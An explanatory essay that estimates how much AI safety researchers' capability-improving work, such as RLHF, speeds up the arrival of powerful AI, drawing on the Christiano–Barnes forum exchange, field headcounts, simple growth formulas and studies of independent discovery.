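# How Much a Safety Researcher's Work on AI Capabilities Speeds Up AI

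## The question and the two main answers

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of this work also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks, which brings more powerful systems somewhat closer. Safety researchers have argued for years about how much closer, because the answer affects which projects they take on, what they publish and whom they are willing to work for.

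Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes a language model follow instructions more faithfully. In her tests, the model deceives its users less often. It also writes better code, because it does what the user asked more reliably. She can drop the method, develop it inside one company, publish it now, or publish it in a year. If she publishes, other safety researchers can build on her work, and so can any company that wants a better product. To decide, she needs to estimate how much safety the method adds and how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of her. The speed-up is hard to estimate because somebody else might have published much the same method a few months later.

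The best-known method of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people judge better. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped to develop it at OpenAI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he discussed whether he regrets inventing RLHF and whether alignment work is bound to be dual-use, meaning that it serves capabilities as well as safety.

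### Terms

A *capability contribution* is a result, method, tool or organisation that makes AI systems more generally able, whatever the motive behind it. The instruction-following method above is one. A defence against trojans (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) probably isn't. Dan H argued in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that such research improves the understanding of trojans without making models better at coding or giving them new general skills. Here, the capabilities field includes everyone who makes capability contributions, even people who think of themselves as working on safety.

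*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. If the researcher publishes a method in January and a rival would have published an equally good one in March, her counterfactual impact is two months of earlier access, no matter how many products use it.

*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would have done the same work if this person had not. An engineer who turns down a job at a large AI company is highly replaceable if the company hires an almost equally good applicant the following week.

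*Timeline shift* is how much earlier, in hours, days or weeks, powerful AI arrives because of a contribution. Getting one training method two months earlier might bring powerful AI forward by only a day (an invented figure), because progress also depends on chips, data and many other people's ideas.

A highly replaceable contribution, one that others would soon have made anyway, shifts the timeline only slightly. A contribution that nobody else would have made can also barely shift the timeline, if it does little to improve AI systems' capabilities.

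### Why a speed-up matters

Safeguards take time to invent and test, and laws and institutions take time to build. If more capable systems arrive before the safeguards they need, somebody may deploy them anyway. So people who worry about the harms want safety to advance faster than capabilities, and they see a speed-up in capabilities as a drawback even when it comes from safety work. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, describes slower scaling as a way to buy time for mitigation, and calls this view quite widespread among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

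Speed alone does not settle the matter, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions that are easy to run together. Let $\tau_{\rm AI}$ be the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\rm response}$ the time that people need to assess such a change and respond adequately. When $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, changes come faster than responses. That may still be tolerable, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back deployment until further controls are ready. The gap between capability and control widens only when

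$$\frac{dC_{\rm AI}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\rm control}}{dt},$$

where $C_{\rm AI}$ stands for the capability of the systems and $C_{\rm control}$ for people's ability to control them. The researcher's method raises both quantities. Whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on which of them it raises more, and a person can't tell that from the speed-up alone.

This reasoning leads to a policy of differential technological development, which means delaying risky technologies while investing in research that reduces the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by another year might lower total existential risk even if nobody can slow other dangerous technologies, since AI is probably the largest risk among them. But if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of it will eventually remove less risk than is added by the chance that somebody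 builds another dangerous technology that year, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The argument therefore supports delaying AI by years, but probably not by centuries.

Some people doubt that slower progress is safer. In the model of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations hold the newest capabilities and use them defensively, while small organisations get the same capabilities some years later and may use them to attack. Faster science widens the large organisations' lead, which raises the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities. This holds even if AI gives small organisations early access to some of the newer capabilities, as long as they don't get all of them. But the result depends on the danger coming from organisations behind the frontier. Many alignment researchers worry most about a frontier system that its own developer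 cannot control, and a longer lead over small organisations would not help much with that.

### The exchange of 2021

Both main answers to the question of speed-up appear within a few lines of each other in Christiano's *AMA* (2021). He ran this question-and-answer thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, shortly after leaving OpenAI to do more theoretical work at his new Alignment Research Center.

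One question asked him to suppose that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly turned out bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. Christiano listed five possibilities in roughly descending order of plausibility. At the top he put crowding out people who would have done better work on alignment. Hastening dangerous AI came last, and he gave two ways in which it could happen: developers might need alignment techniques to build any AI system with a large impact, or the techniques might promise to let developers actually benefit from AI and so give them a reason to build and deploy more of it. (Elsewhere in the thread, asked what work he was most proud of, he named making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it as one of two candidates.)

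He added that, for people who seriously try to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is usually far more important than the possibility that it does net harm. He doubted that anyone changes the world a great deal by accident. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that some people had set out to create artificial intelligence because intelligence is good and has useful tasks to do. A well-meaning person would start that sort of project, and it had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. Filan concluded that anyone working in the same area should watch for similar mistakes.

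Christiano's response gives the first answer. He sympathized with extreme caution in biosecurity, where it does seem easier to make things worse than better, but he felt differently about AI. He wrote that even if he worked full time on pushing the field forward, he would be "a small part of that effort". He did a much larger share of the work that people would regret losing if the field went faster, and he wasn't trying to push the field forward anyway. So he was comfortable with the expected harms and benefits unless alignment work wasn't helping much, and in that case he would have more important reasons to stop doing it.

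The argument depends heavily on that last step, which makes the speed-up almost irrelevant to the decision. If alignment work helps, its benefit exceeds the small harm from speeding up AI, and if it doesn't help, it is a waste of time whatever it does to timelines. But if the work helps only somewhat, whether it is worth doing depends on the size of the speed-up. Christiano thought the speed-up was small because he is one person among very many. He was in effect estimating a person's share of the results from their share of the effort.

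The reply disputes this. It seems to be by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A later forum discussion credits her with a comment in this thread predicting that safety researchers would speed up AI quite a bit. She argues that if safety researchers are broadly correct about AI safety, they are right about some important things in how AI development will go, and the rest of the machine-learning community is surprisingly wrong about those things. That advantage may let safety researchers contribute as much as "a much larger fraction of the field".

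It is hard for a safety researcher to deny the condition that the community is right about AI, because someone who thought it was wrong would have little reason to do the work. The next step is more doubtful, because a person can be right that advanced AI is dangerous and have no special idea of how to build it. Barnes's argument requires some of the community's correct beliefs to help with building AI, such as a belief about which methods will work. That was at least plausible in 2021, and she claimed no more than that. She wrote that safety researchers are "maybe" able to contribute this much, and she thought Christiano's overall point probably still stood. She objected that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to the rest of the field.

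The two positions are closer than a short summary suggests. Neither person thought the speed-up was zero or concluded that alignment researchers should stop. Both were also describing the field as it was in spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were trying to build general AI.

### Where the two answers part

Neither Christiano nor Barnes gave a figure for the speed-up. To get one, somebody would have to estimate four quantities.

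Christiano's argument requires his share of capabilities work to be small and his share of safety work to be much larger. The second requirement is less secure because people disagree about how much safety research others do anyway. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the post about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right about how much safety work comes from outside the forum's community. The commenter thought it more likely that the outside work should be discounted more heavily, since alignment probably needs focused attention and research with other aims may not help with the core problems. If the post is right, any one researcher in that community is a smaller part of the safety effort than a count of its members would suggest.

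Barnes's objection is mostly about rediscovery delay, the time until someone else would have found the same idea or an equally good substitute. Her premise that the wider field was not thinking along the same lines has some support. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". But safety researchers may overrate their technical ideas. According to one comment in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, came to overrate their capability ideas because MIRI's plan required it to reach the frontier of AI research with much safer designs.

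Christiano's thread also contains a rough guess that shows how much depends on this delay. Christiano was asked how many ideas of the size of the ReLU (a simple function that makes deep neural networks easier to train) still separated the field from human-level AI. He thought it more likely than not that such ideas multiply the gains from better hardware. He then guessed that ten orders of magnitude of improvement remained, about half of them from software, and that the software half was perhaps five to ten times what the ReLU had contributed. He called the numbers made up and warned that they might imply much shorter timelines than he normally believed. By these numbers, one idea of that size would provide 10 to 20 per cent of all remaining software progress, which is an enormous contribution for one person. The effect on timelines is small only if somebody else would soon have found the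 idea, or something as good. Christiano remarked that the counterfactual is hard to define for activation functions such as the ReLU.

A count of researchers also misses indirect effects, such as the people a researcher persuades, the money she attracts and the companies founded because of her arguments. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* held that ideas from the safety community and its neighbours played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the effect on timelines was therefore quite large. The commenter was unsure whether the world would be better without the three companies. A researcher who spends no time on capabilities could also do harm in a way that Christiano lists, by providing social cover for irresponsible projects that want to look as if they contribute to alignment.

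The remaining quantity is the safety gained. It affects the estimates of both benefit and harm, because the harm from losing a month depends on what safety researchers would have done with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models rules for slowing AI development, illustrates how sensitive the answer can be. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the paper's fitted model, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development must slow so much that a lower monthly danger lasts for many more months. Under the same assumption, a pause that keeps safety research going lowers the probability by 20.5 points. These results come from one model, and according to the paper, the comparison changes with the convention used for the hazards. Because slowing down can either raise or lower the risk in this model,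 a researcher who knew exactly how far her work had shifted the timeline would still not know how much harm it did.

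## Estimating one researcher's share of progress

In 2021 Christiano inferred his share of the results from his share of the effort. Converting that share into hours or days of speedup requires knowing how many people do capabilities work and how much faster they progress when one more person joins them.

### The formula

Suppose $N$ equally productive researchers work on capabilities, and the rate of progress is proportional to $N^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to parallel effort. A 1% increase in the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about $\lambda$%. Doubling the field doubles the rate if $\lambda = 1$, but if $\lambda = 0.5$ the rate rises by only about 40%, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers.

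One more researcher multiplies the rate by

$$\left(\frac{N+1}{N}\right)^{\lambda} \approx 1 + \frac{\lambda}{N}.$$

After she has worked for $T$ years, the field has made the progress that would otherwise have taken about $T(1+\lambda/N)$ years. She has moved it ahead by

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\lambda T}{N}\ \text{years}.$$

With the illustrative round numbers $N = 10{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, one researcher-year (a year of full-time work by one researcher of average productivity) brings powerful AI forward by 0.00005 years, or about 26 minutes.

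Most safety researchers spend little of their time on capabilities. Suppose 1,000 of them each add, as a by-product, a tenth of what an average capabilities researcher adds. Together they equal 100 capabilities researchers and shift the timeline by $0.5 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 0.005$ years, or about 1.8 days, for every year they work. The shift falls to 4.4 hours a year if each adds only a hundredth, and rises to about 18 days if each adds as much as a full-time capabilities researcher.

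All of this assumes that the field stays the same size, and it has been growing fast. Suppose powerful AI arrives once the field has done some fixed amount of research. An extra researcher-year contributes a certain amount towards that total, but a larger field would get through the same amount in less time. If the field has $N_0$ researchers when she works and $N_1$ when powerful AI arrives, then

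$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\lambda T}{N_0}\left(\frac{N_0}{N_1}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

If the field quadruples to 40,000 before powerful AI arrives, the estimate falls from 26 minutes to 13. The correction matters more for early work. For someone who spent a year on capabilities when the field had 1,000 people (another invented figure), the simple formula gives 4.4 hours, but the corrected estimate is only about 42 minutes if the field later grew to 40,000. Early researchers still have more effect than later ones, but the difference is much smaller than their shares of the field would suggest.

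### Counting the people

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed every organisation he could find and used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. His technical list has 620 people at 68 active organisations. He fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year, which would bring the technical total to about 750 by September 2026. The actual total may well be higher, since his 2022 model predicted only 484 technical people for 2025.

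The total is probably too low for another reason. McAleese agreed with a commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and so missed many who do the same work without the label. Other errors make the total too high. For example, the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. So 1,000 is a reasonable round number for the size of the technical community. Only about 85 people on the list work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but they probably matter more for the speed-up than their number suggests, because they can get an idea into a frontier model without publishing it.

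Capabilities researchers are harder to count, because the available figures for companies mostly cover all staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1* (2026), as reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. That figure includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to project that OpenAI will have 7,400 employees in 2027, after growth of 1.7 times a year, which implies about 4,400 in 2026. Together the two companies would then have nearly 10,000 employees. Perhaps half of them do research or engineering that improves the models, but nobody outside the companies knows the fraction.

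Even the total headcounts are uncertain. According to the same post, market-research firms often give higher numbers than the media reports that Epoch AI relies on, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. Comparisons between companies are also rough, because Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts only the main AI division of a company like Google, so OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may be missing. The database also leaves out Alibaba, for lack of data. A guess of 10,000 capabilities researchers at all frontier laboratories, including Google's and the Chinese ones, could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

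### Which people to divide by

The shift from one researcher-year is inversely proportional to $N$, so it seems to depend heavily on who counts toward $N$. All the field sizes in this table are illustrative.

| Researchers counted | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (machine learning as a whole) | 1.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 10,000 (frontier laboratories) | 13 minutes | 26 minutes | 53 minutes |
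| 1,000 (teams closest to the leading models) | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 8.8 hours |

Much of this difference comes from dividing progress among all machine learning researchers and then wrongly treating someone who does frontier work as an average member of the field. Suppose machine learning has 100,000 researchers, and the 10,000 at frontier laboratories make 90 per cent of the progress towards powerful AI. An average member of the whole field then shifts the timeline by 2.6 minutes a year. A frontier researcher is nine times as productive as that average, so she shifts it by about 24 minutes a year, almost the same as in the calculation with frontier laboratories alone.

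A similar check applies to estimates that count only the people working on the same problem. If $n$ people work on a problem that supplies a fraction $s$ of all progress, one more of them shifts the timeline by about $\lambda s T / n$ years. With 100 people on a problem that supplies 1 per cent of progress, the shift is again 26 minutes. If the same 100 people supply 10 per cent, it is 4.4 hours. A small group probably also duplicates less work, which would raise $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, counting only this group gives a larger estimate only when the problem's share of progress exceeds its share of researchers. Barnes's objection to Christiano amounts to a claim that safety researchers can sometimes identify such problems.

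Nor does a problem's share of progress stay fixed while people work on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider training that needs two processes whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2},$$

where $A$ is overall efficiency and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both cost the same, making one of them 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once somebody has made that process nine times cheaper, it accounts for only a tenth of the cost, and another 1 per cent improvement adds only 0.1 per cent. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency, however many people work on it.

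### What an extra researcher adds

Economists have a standard model for the exponent $\lambda$, which they owe to Charles Jones. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in the form

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ improves, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the field advances.

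Estimating $\lambda$ from data on past progress is difficult. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in the model equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. (They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make it about 2.) But a ratio of 1 fits both $\lambda = \beta = 0.25$ and $\lambda = \beta = 1$, and one researcher-year among 10,000 is worth 13 minutes in the first case and 53 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate value for $\lambda$.

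They do cite the best-known empirical finding in this literature, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, existing knowledge helps so little with finding more that steady progress requires an ever-growing research effort. It would be natural to think that one researcher's effect on the timeline must therefore be smaller still. In this model it isn't. Rearranging the equation gives

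$$\int L^{\lambda}\,dt = \int A^{\beta-1}\,dA.$$

The right-hand side depends only on where the field starts and the efficiency it has to reach. If ideas get harder to find, the field needs more research in total, but an extra researcher-year still reduces the remaining research by the same amount. The formula for a growing field therefore holds for any value of $\beta$, provided the field sizes $N_0$ and $N_1$ stay the same. Harder ideas reduce the shift only indirectly, if they delay powerful AI until the field is larger.

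Companies' spending gives a better clue to $\lambda$. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, we can estimate how much a little more of an input would help from the share of the budget spent on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By this reasoning, 1 per cent more researchers with the same computers would add only about a third of a per cent to research effort. That puts $\lambda$ at about a third and cuts the 26 minutes to about 18, though $\lambda$ would be lower if additional research effort had diminishing returns of its own. But companies may not divide their budgets well, in which case the shares reflect only what they believe about the value of people and chips.

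A shortage of computing power could push $\lambda$ lower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training runs of its models. A new researcher has to take her share of the computing power for experiments from her colleagues. If every useful idea needs a fixed amount of computing power and none is spare, she adds nothing unless her ideas are better than the ones they displace or her work lets experiments use less computing power. If careful thought can replace many of the experiments, she adds a good deal more. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well people and computing power substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. As a simple test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they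 would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answer for twice the researchers would give $\lambda$ directly. A manager who expected 1.4 times the progress would imply a value of about 0.5, and one who expected 1.25 times would imply about a third.

Developers also get a lot of progress from using more chips rather than from people's ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that better algorithms raised computing efficiency more than ten-thousand-fold over ten years, while the amount of computing rose ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied a little over a third of the combined growth. If a researcher speeds up only that part, and $\lambda$ is a third, a year of her work speeds up AI by about 6 minutes. This estimate is somewhat too low, because better algorithms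 also improve products, and the revenue from them pays for more chips.

### Unequal contributions

So far we have treated every researcher as average, but research output is probably very unequal. Suppose, for illustration, that the most productive 1 per cent of the field makes 30 per cent of the progress. Each of those people then makes as much progress as 30 average researchers, so in the original example one of them shifts the timeline by about 13 hours a year. Each of the others shifts it by about 19 minutes. The expected value for a researcher we know nothing about is still 26 minutes, but hardly anyone's actual effect would be that size.

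The history of algorithms suggests that some ideas contribute much more than others. Gundlach and colleagues find that most of the efficiency gains came from innovations whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, and only a minor share came from improvements that help equally at every scale of training. By itself this doesn't show how many people deserve the credit, but it is hard to reconcile with thousands of researchers each adding a small improvement of similar size.

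The same finding bears on what safety researchers can contribute. Many of them work outside the large companies and test their ideas on small models, where an advantage that grows with scale may be too small to notice. In such cases a frontier laboratory has to recognise and scale up the idea, and it gets most of the benefit when it does. Even then, the gain may have to wait for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability is

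$$C = \min(A, T_c)\cdot T_c,$$

with $T_c$ for the computing power used in training. Once $A$ exceeds $T_c$, a better algorithm adds nothing at all until somebody builds more computing capacity. They also offer a more optimistic reading. The field may have found algorithms that suit large computers because it expected to have large computers, and it might have found other ones if chips had been scarce.

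One person's results are also uneven over a career. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of finding something that brings powerful AI 18 days closer, and otherwise contributes nothing. Her expected effect is again about 26 minutes a year. That average is a fair guide when she is deciding whether to do the work at all, but it is nearly useless once she has found the idea and is deciding whether to publish it, because the effect of publishing depends on how soon somebody else would find it.

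### AI systems as researchers

A headcount leaves out the growing amount of research work done by AI. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Between July and September, each of its engineers added, on average, 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

AI tools reduce the newcomer's share of the work only if they do research in addition to people, or if others have them and she doesn't. If they make every researcher in the field four times as productive, including her, her share stays the same. But suppose agents working on their own do as much research as 30,000 average people. The field then has the equivalent of 40,000 researchers, and one human researcher-year shifts the timeline by 6.6 minutes instead of 26. The result is the same for a safety researcher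 outside the companies whose 10,000 competitors are each four times as productive as she is. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. An outsider without such tools would then shift the timeline by at most 16 seconds a year.

The available figures are a poor basis for estimating how many researchers the agents are equivalent to. They come from the company itself, the most recent ones from a document meant to interest investors. They also measure code, and a laboratory can produce far more code without learning much more about how to build better models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Either their output then rose more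 than fivefold within a quarter, or this figure and the most recent one count different things.

Estimated gains in productivity are much smaller than estimated gains in code volume. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported being about 4 times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but that growth can't be converted into a number of researchers without the starting share.

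People are still needed for some steps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says that human code review has become its bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the overall gain from speeding up the others. Until the companies automate review too, agents that write 90 per cent of the code are worth much less than nine times the human workforce. Somebody who is good at the slow steps might even become more valuable as the agents improve.

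AI labour also affects how much of an early contribution survives until powerful AI arrives. When a field grows because companies hire people and buy chips, an earlier lead shrinks, as in the formula with $N_0$ and $N_1$. Growth from better algorithms doesn't shrink the lead. If a researcher's idea puts the field 26 minutes ahead, the improved AIs that do research also arrive 26 minutes sooner, so the lead stays at 26 minutes however fast progress becomes. $N_1$ should therefore include the growth that companies pay for but not the growth from better algorithms.

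AI is raising research productivity, but the field's growth still seems to depend on hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without additional people or chips if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Even if the self-reported fourfold productivity gain is accurate, the increase has been about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, though they think the figure is rising. For now, hiring and chip purchases are probably still shrinking the head start that any one researcher gives the field.

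## Estimating how long others would have taken

A researcher can't use an average such as the 26 minutes per researcher-year to work out how much one particular idea would speed up AI, because an idea's effect has little to do with the effort it took. She needs to know how much the idea helps and how long the field would otherwise have gone without it.

### The speed-up from one idea

Suppose an idea raises the field's rate of progress by a fraction $g$, and without her somebody else would have found it after a delay of $D$ years. During those years the field makes $(1+g)D$ years' worth of progress at the old rate instead of $D$. After that it has the idea either way and moves at the same speed, so powerful AI arrives earlier by

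$$\Delta t = \frac{gD}{1+g} \approx gD.$$

If $g$ is 2 per cent, a delay of 3 months gives a timeline shift of about 2 days, 18 months gives about 11 days, and 5 years gives about 36 days. Her share of the field's effort is the same in all three cases. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and $\lambda = 0.5$, a shift of 11 days takes 600 years of work by average researchers, though she may have had the idea in an afternoon. If a rival would have published the same thing a week later, the shift is about three and a half hours.

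The effect on overall progress, $g$, is easy to overestimate. If a step takes up a tenth of the work, a method that saves a fifth of the time on that step speeds up the whole by about 2 per cent, provided the step is a bottleneck. If researchers would spend the time saved waiting for chips anyway, the method does not speed up progress.

Many advances also give a single gain and leave the rate of progress almost unchanged. Suppose a better optimiser makes training 10 per cent cheaper and does nothing for later research. As long as the field lacks it, its models are slightly worse than they could be. When somebody else finds it, the field catches up completely, and if that happens before powerful AI arrives, the timeline shift is zero. (In practice, cheaper training also lets researchers run more experiments, so $g$ is usually somewhat above zero.)

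At the other extreme, the shift equals the delay. In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked LessWrong readers for *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. One reply describes a hypothetical science with a single important discovery each year, each dependent on the one before. Making next year's discovery today would bring all the later ones forward by a year. AI research probably isn't much like this, since people who get stuck on one problem can usually work on another.

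The formula also assumes that the idea has no near substitute. If the field would have used another method that gave it 1.5 per cent in the meantime, only the remaining 0.5 per cent counts, and a delay of 18 months shifts the timeline by less than 3 days. A reply in Wentworth's thread gives an example from biology. Green fluorescent protein, which comes from a jellyfish, lets biologists see other proteins under a microscope. The commenter knew of nobody else who came close to discovering it, because few people studied how jellyfish glow. But without it, laboratories might have used their next best option for a visible marker, so the field could have waited decades for this protein but only a few years for an adequate substitute.

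The time others would have needed to find an idea counts only until powerful AI arrives. If that happens in three years, an idea that others would have needed five years to find shifts the timeline by 22 days instead of 36. The lead also shrinks if companies later hire more people and buy more chips, just as the lead from a researcher-year does. If the field quadruples, a lead of 11 days shrinks to five or six.

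### What sets the delay

A simple search model helps with $D$. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose $n$ groups look for the idea independently, and each has a small chance $h$ of finding it in any given year. The expected delay is then about

$$D \approx \frac{1}{nh}.$$

If a hundred groups each had a 1 per cent chance per year of reaching the same result, it would take a year on average for one of them to get there. Five groups with a 20 per cent chance each would take the same time. Two groups with a 10 per cent chance each would take five years, however many other people work in the field.

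Christiano and Barnes could both accept this formula. Christiano's argument works for ideas that much of the field is looking for, since a big field finds those quickly. Barnes's objection applies to ideas that few groups are looking for, perhaps because most people think they won't work. The disagreement is about how many of a safety researcher's ideas are of each kind, which can't be worked out from the size of the field.

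Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and often share the same prejudices. If a hundred laboratories all consider an idea hopeless, they add nothing to $n$. But the chance of success usually rises over time, as chips get cheaper and other people publish related results. If the combined chance starts at 20 per cent a year and doubles every year, the expected delay falls from five years to about 1.8. AI agents that run experiments could also raise the chance, though somebody would first have to decide that the idea was worth testing.

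A researcher who is unsure about $D$ should average the possible shifts, weighting each by its probability. Long delays can raise this average a lot even when they are unlikely. Suppose she thinks it 90 per cent likely that others are three months behind her and 10 per cent likely that they are five years behind. With $g$ at 2 per cent, she should expect a shift of about 5 days, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case. So even when somebody else will probably publish soon, that can be a poor reason to treat the speed-up as negligible.

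### How often people discover the same thing

The idea that science doesn't depend on particular people is old. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, assembled 264 such "multiples" and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that a discovery only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

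Two years later, Merton (1963) stated the condition more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that multiple discoveries suggest a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. The second requirement amounts to a large $n$, so even on Merton's view, an idea may take a long time to appear if hardly anyone is working on the problem.

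We also can't tell from long lists of multiples how common they are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* explains that the people who compiled the lists collected discoveries made by two or more people and didn't count those made by only one. 148 multiples would be about three-quarters of 200 discoveries but less than 0.1% of 200,000. Publication creates a bias in the other direction, because the people most capable of making a discovery again stop trying once they hear about it. A result that a rival would have reached a year later then looks as if only one person could have found it.

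Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided much of this by studying a field that keeps a nearly complete record of its results. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. A team that deposits its structure before a rival's becomes public can't have copied from the rival's release. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent.

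On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's. In one race, a team in California released the structure of an enzyme complex two months before a team in Leiden, although the Leiden team had collected its data first. Two per cent of a 0.36-year delay is about two and a half days.

Those four months apply only where a rival had already finished. Gaps of more than about a year hardly ever enter the average, because the database publishes every structure within about a year of its deposit. For the other 95 per cent of projects, the delay would presumably have been longer, but many of them had rivals too. Among the scooped teams with usable dates, 979 had already deposited their structure when the rival's came out, and another 1,778 had collected their data but not yet deposited anything. Counting only finished rivals therefore misses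 most of the teams working toward the same result.

Scientists seem to overestimate this sort of competition. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that, after a team submitted a paper, another team would publish first. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the rate in the data was 3 per cent. If AI researchers make the same mistake, they overestimate how often others are about to publish, and their estimates of $D$ are too short. I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison, though.

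Only about 9 per cent of the scientists contacted replied. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive, whereas AI researchers often post their papers months before a journal or conference accepts them.

Estimates from other fields are also low. New Things Under the Sun describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 1.2 per cent said that somebody had anticipated their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In the same survey, 63 per cent had lost a race at least once, which is what that rate would produce after about 40 projects. In the United States, official disputes over who had invented something first came to about 0.02 per cent of successful patent applications.

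New Things Under the Sun then applies such figures to an idea that its discoverer drops. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. In the search model, the same annual rate gives an expected delay of 33 to 50 years. An idea with $g$ at 2 per cent would then be worth eight months to a year, if powerful AI were far enough away for the whole delay to count.

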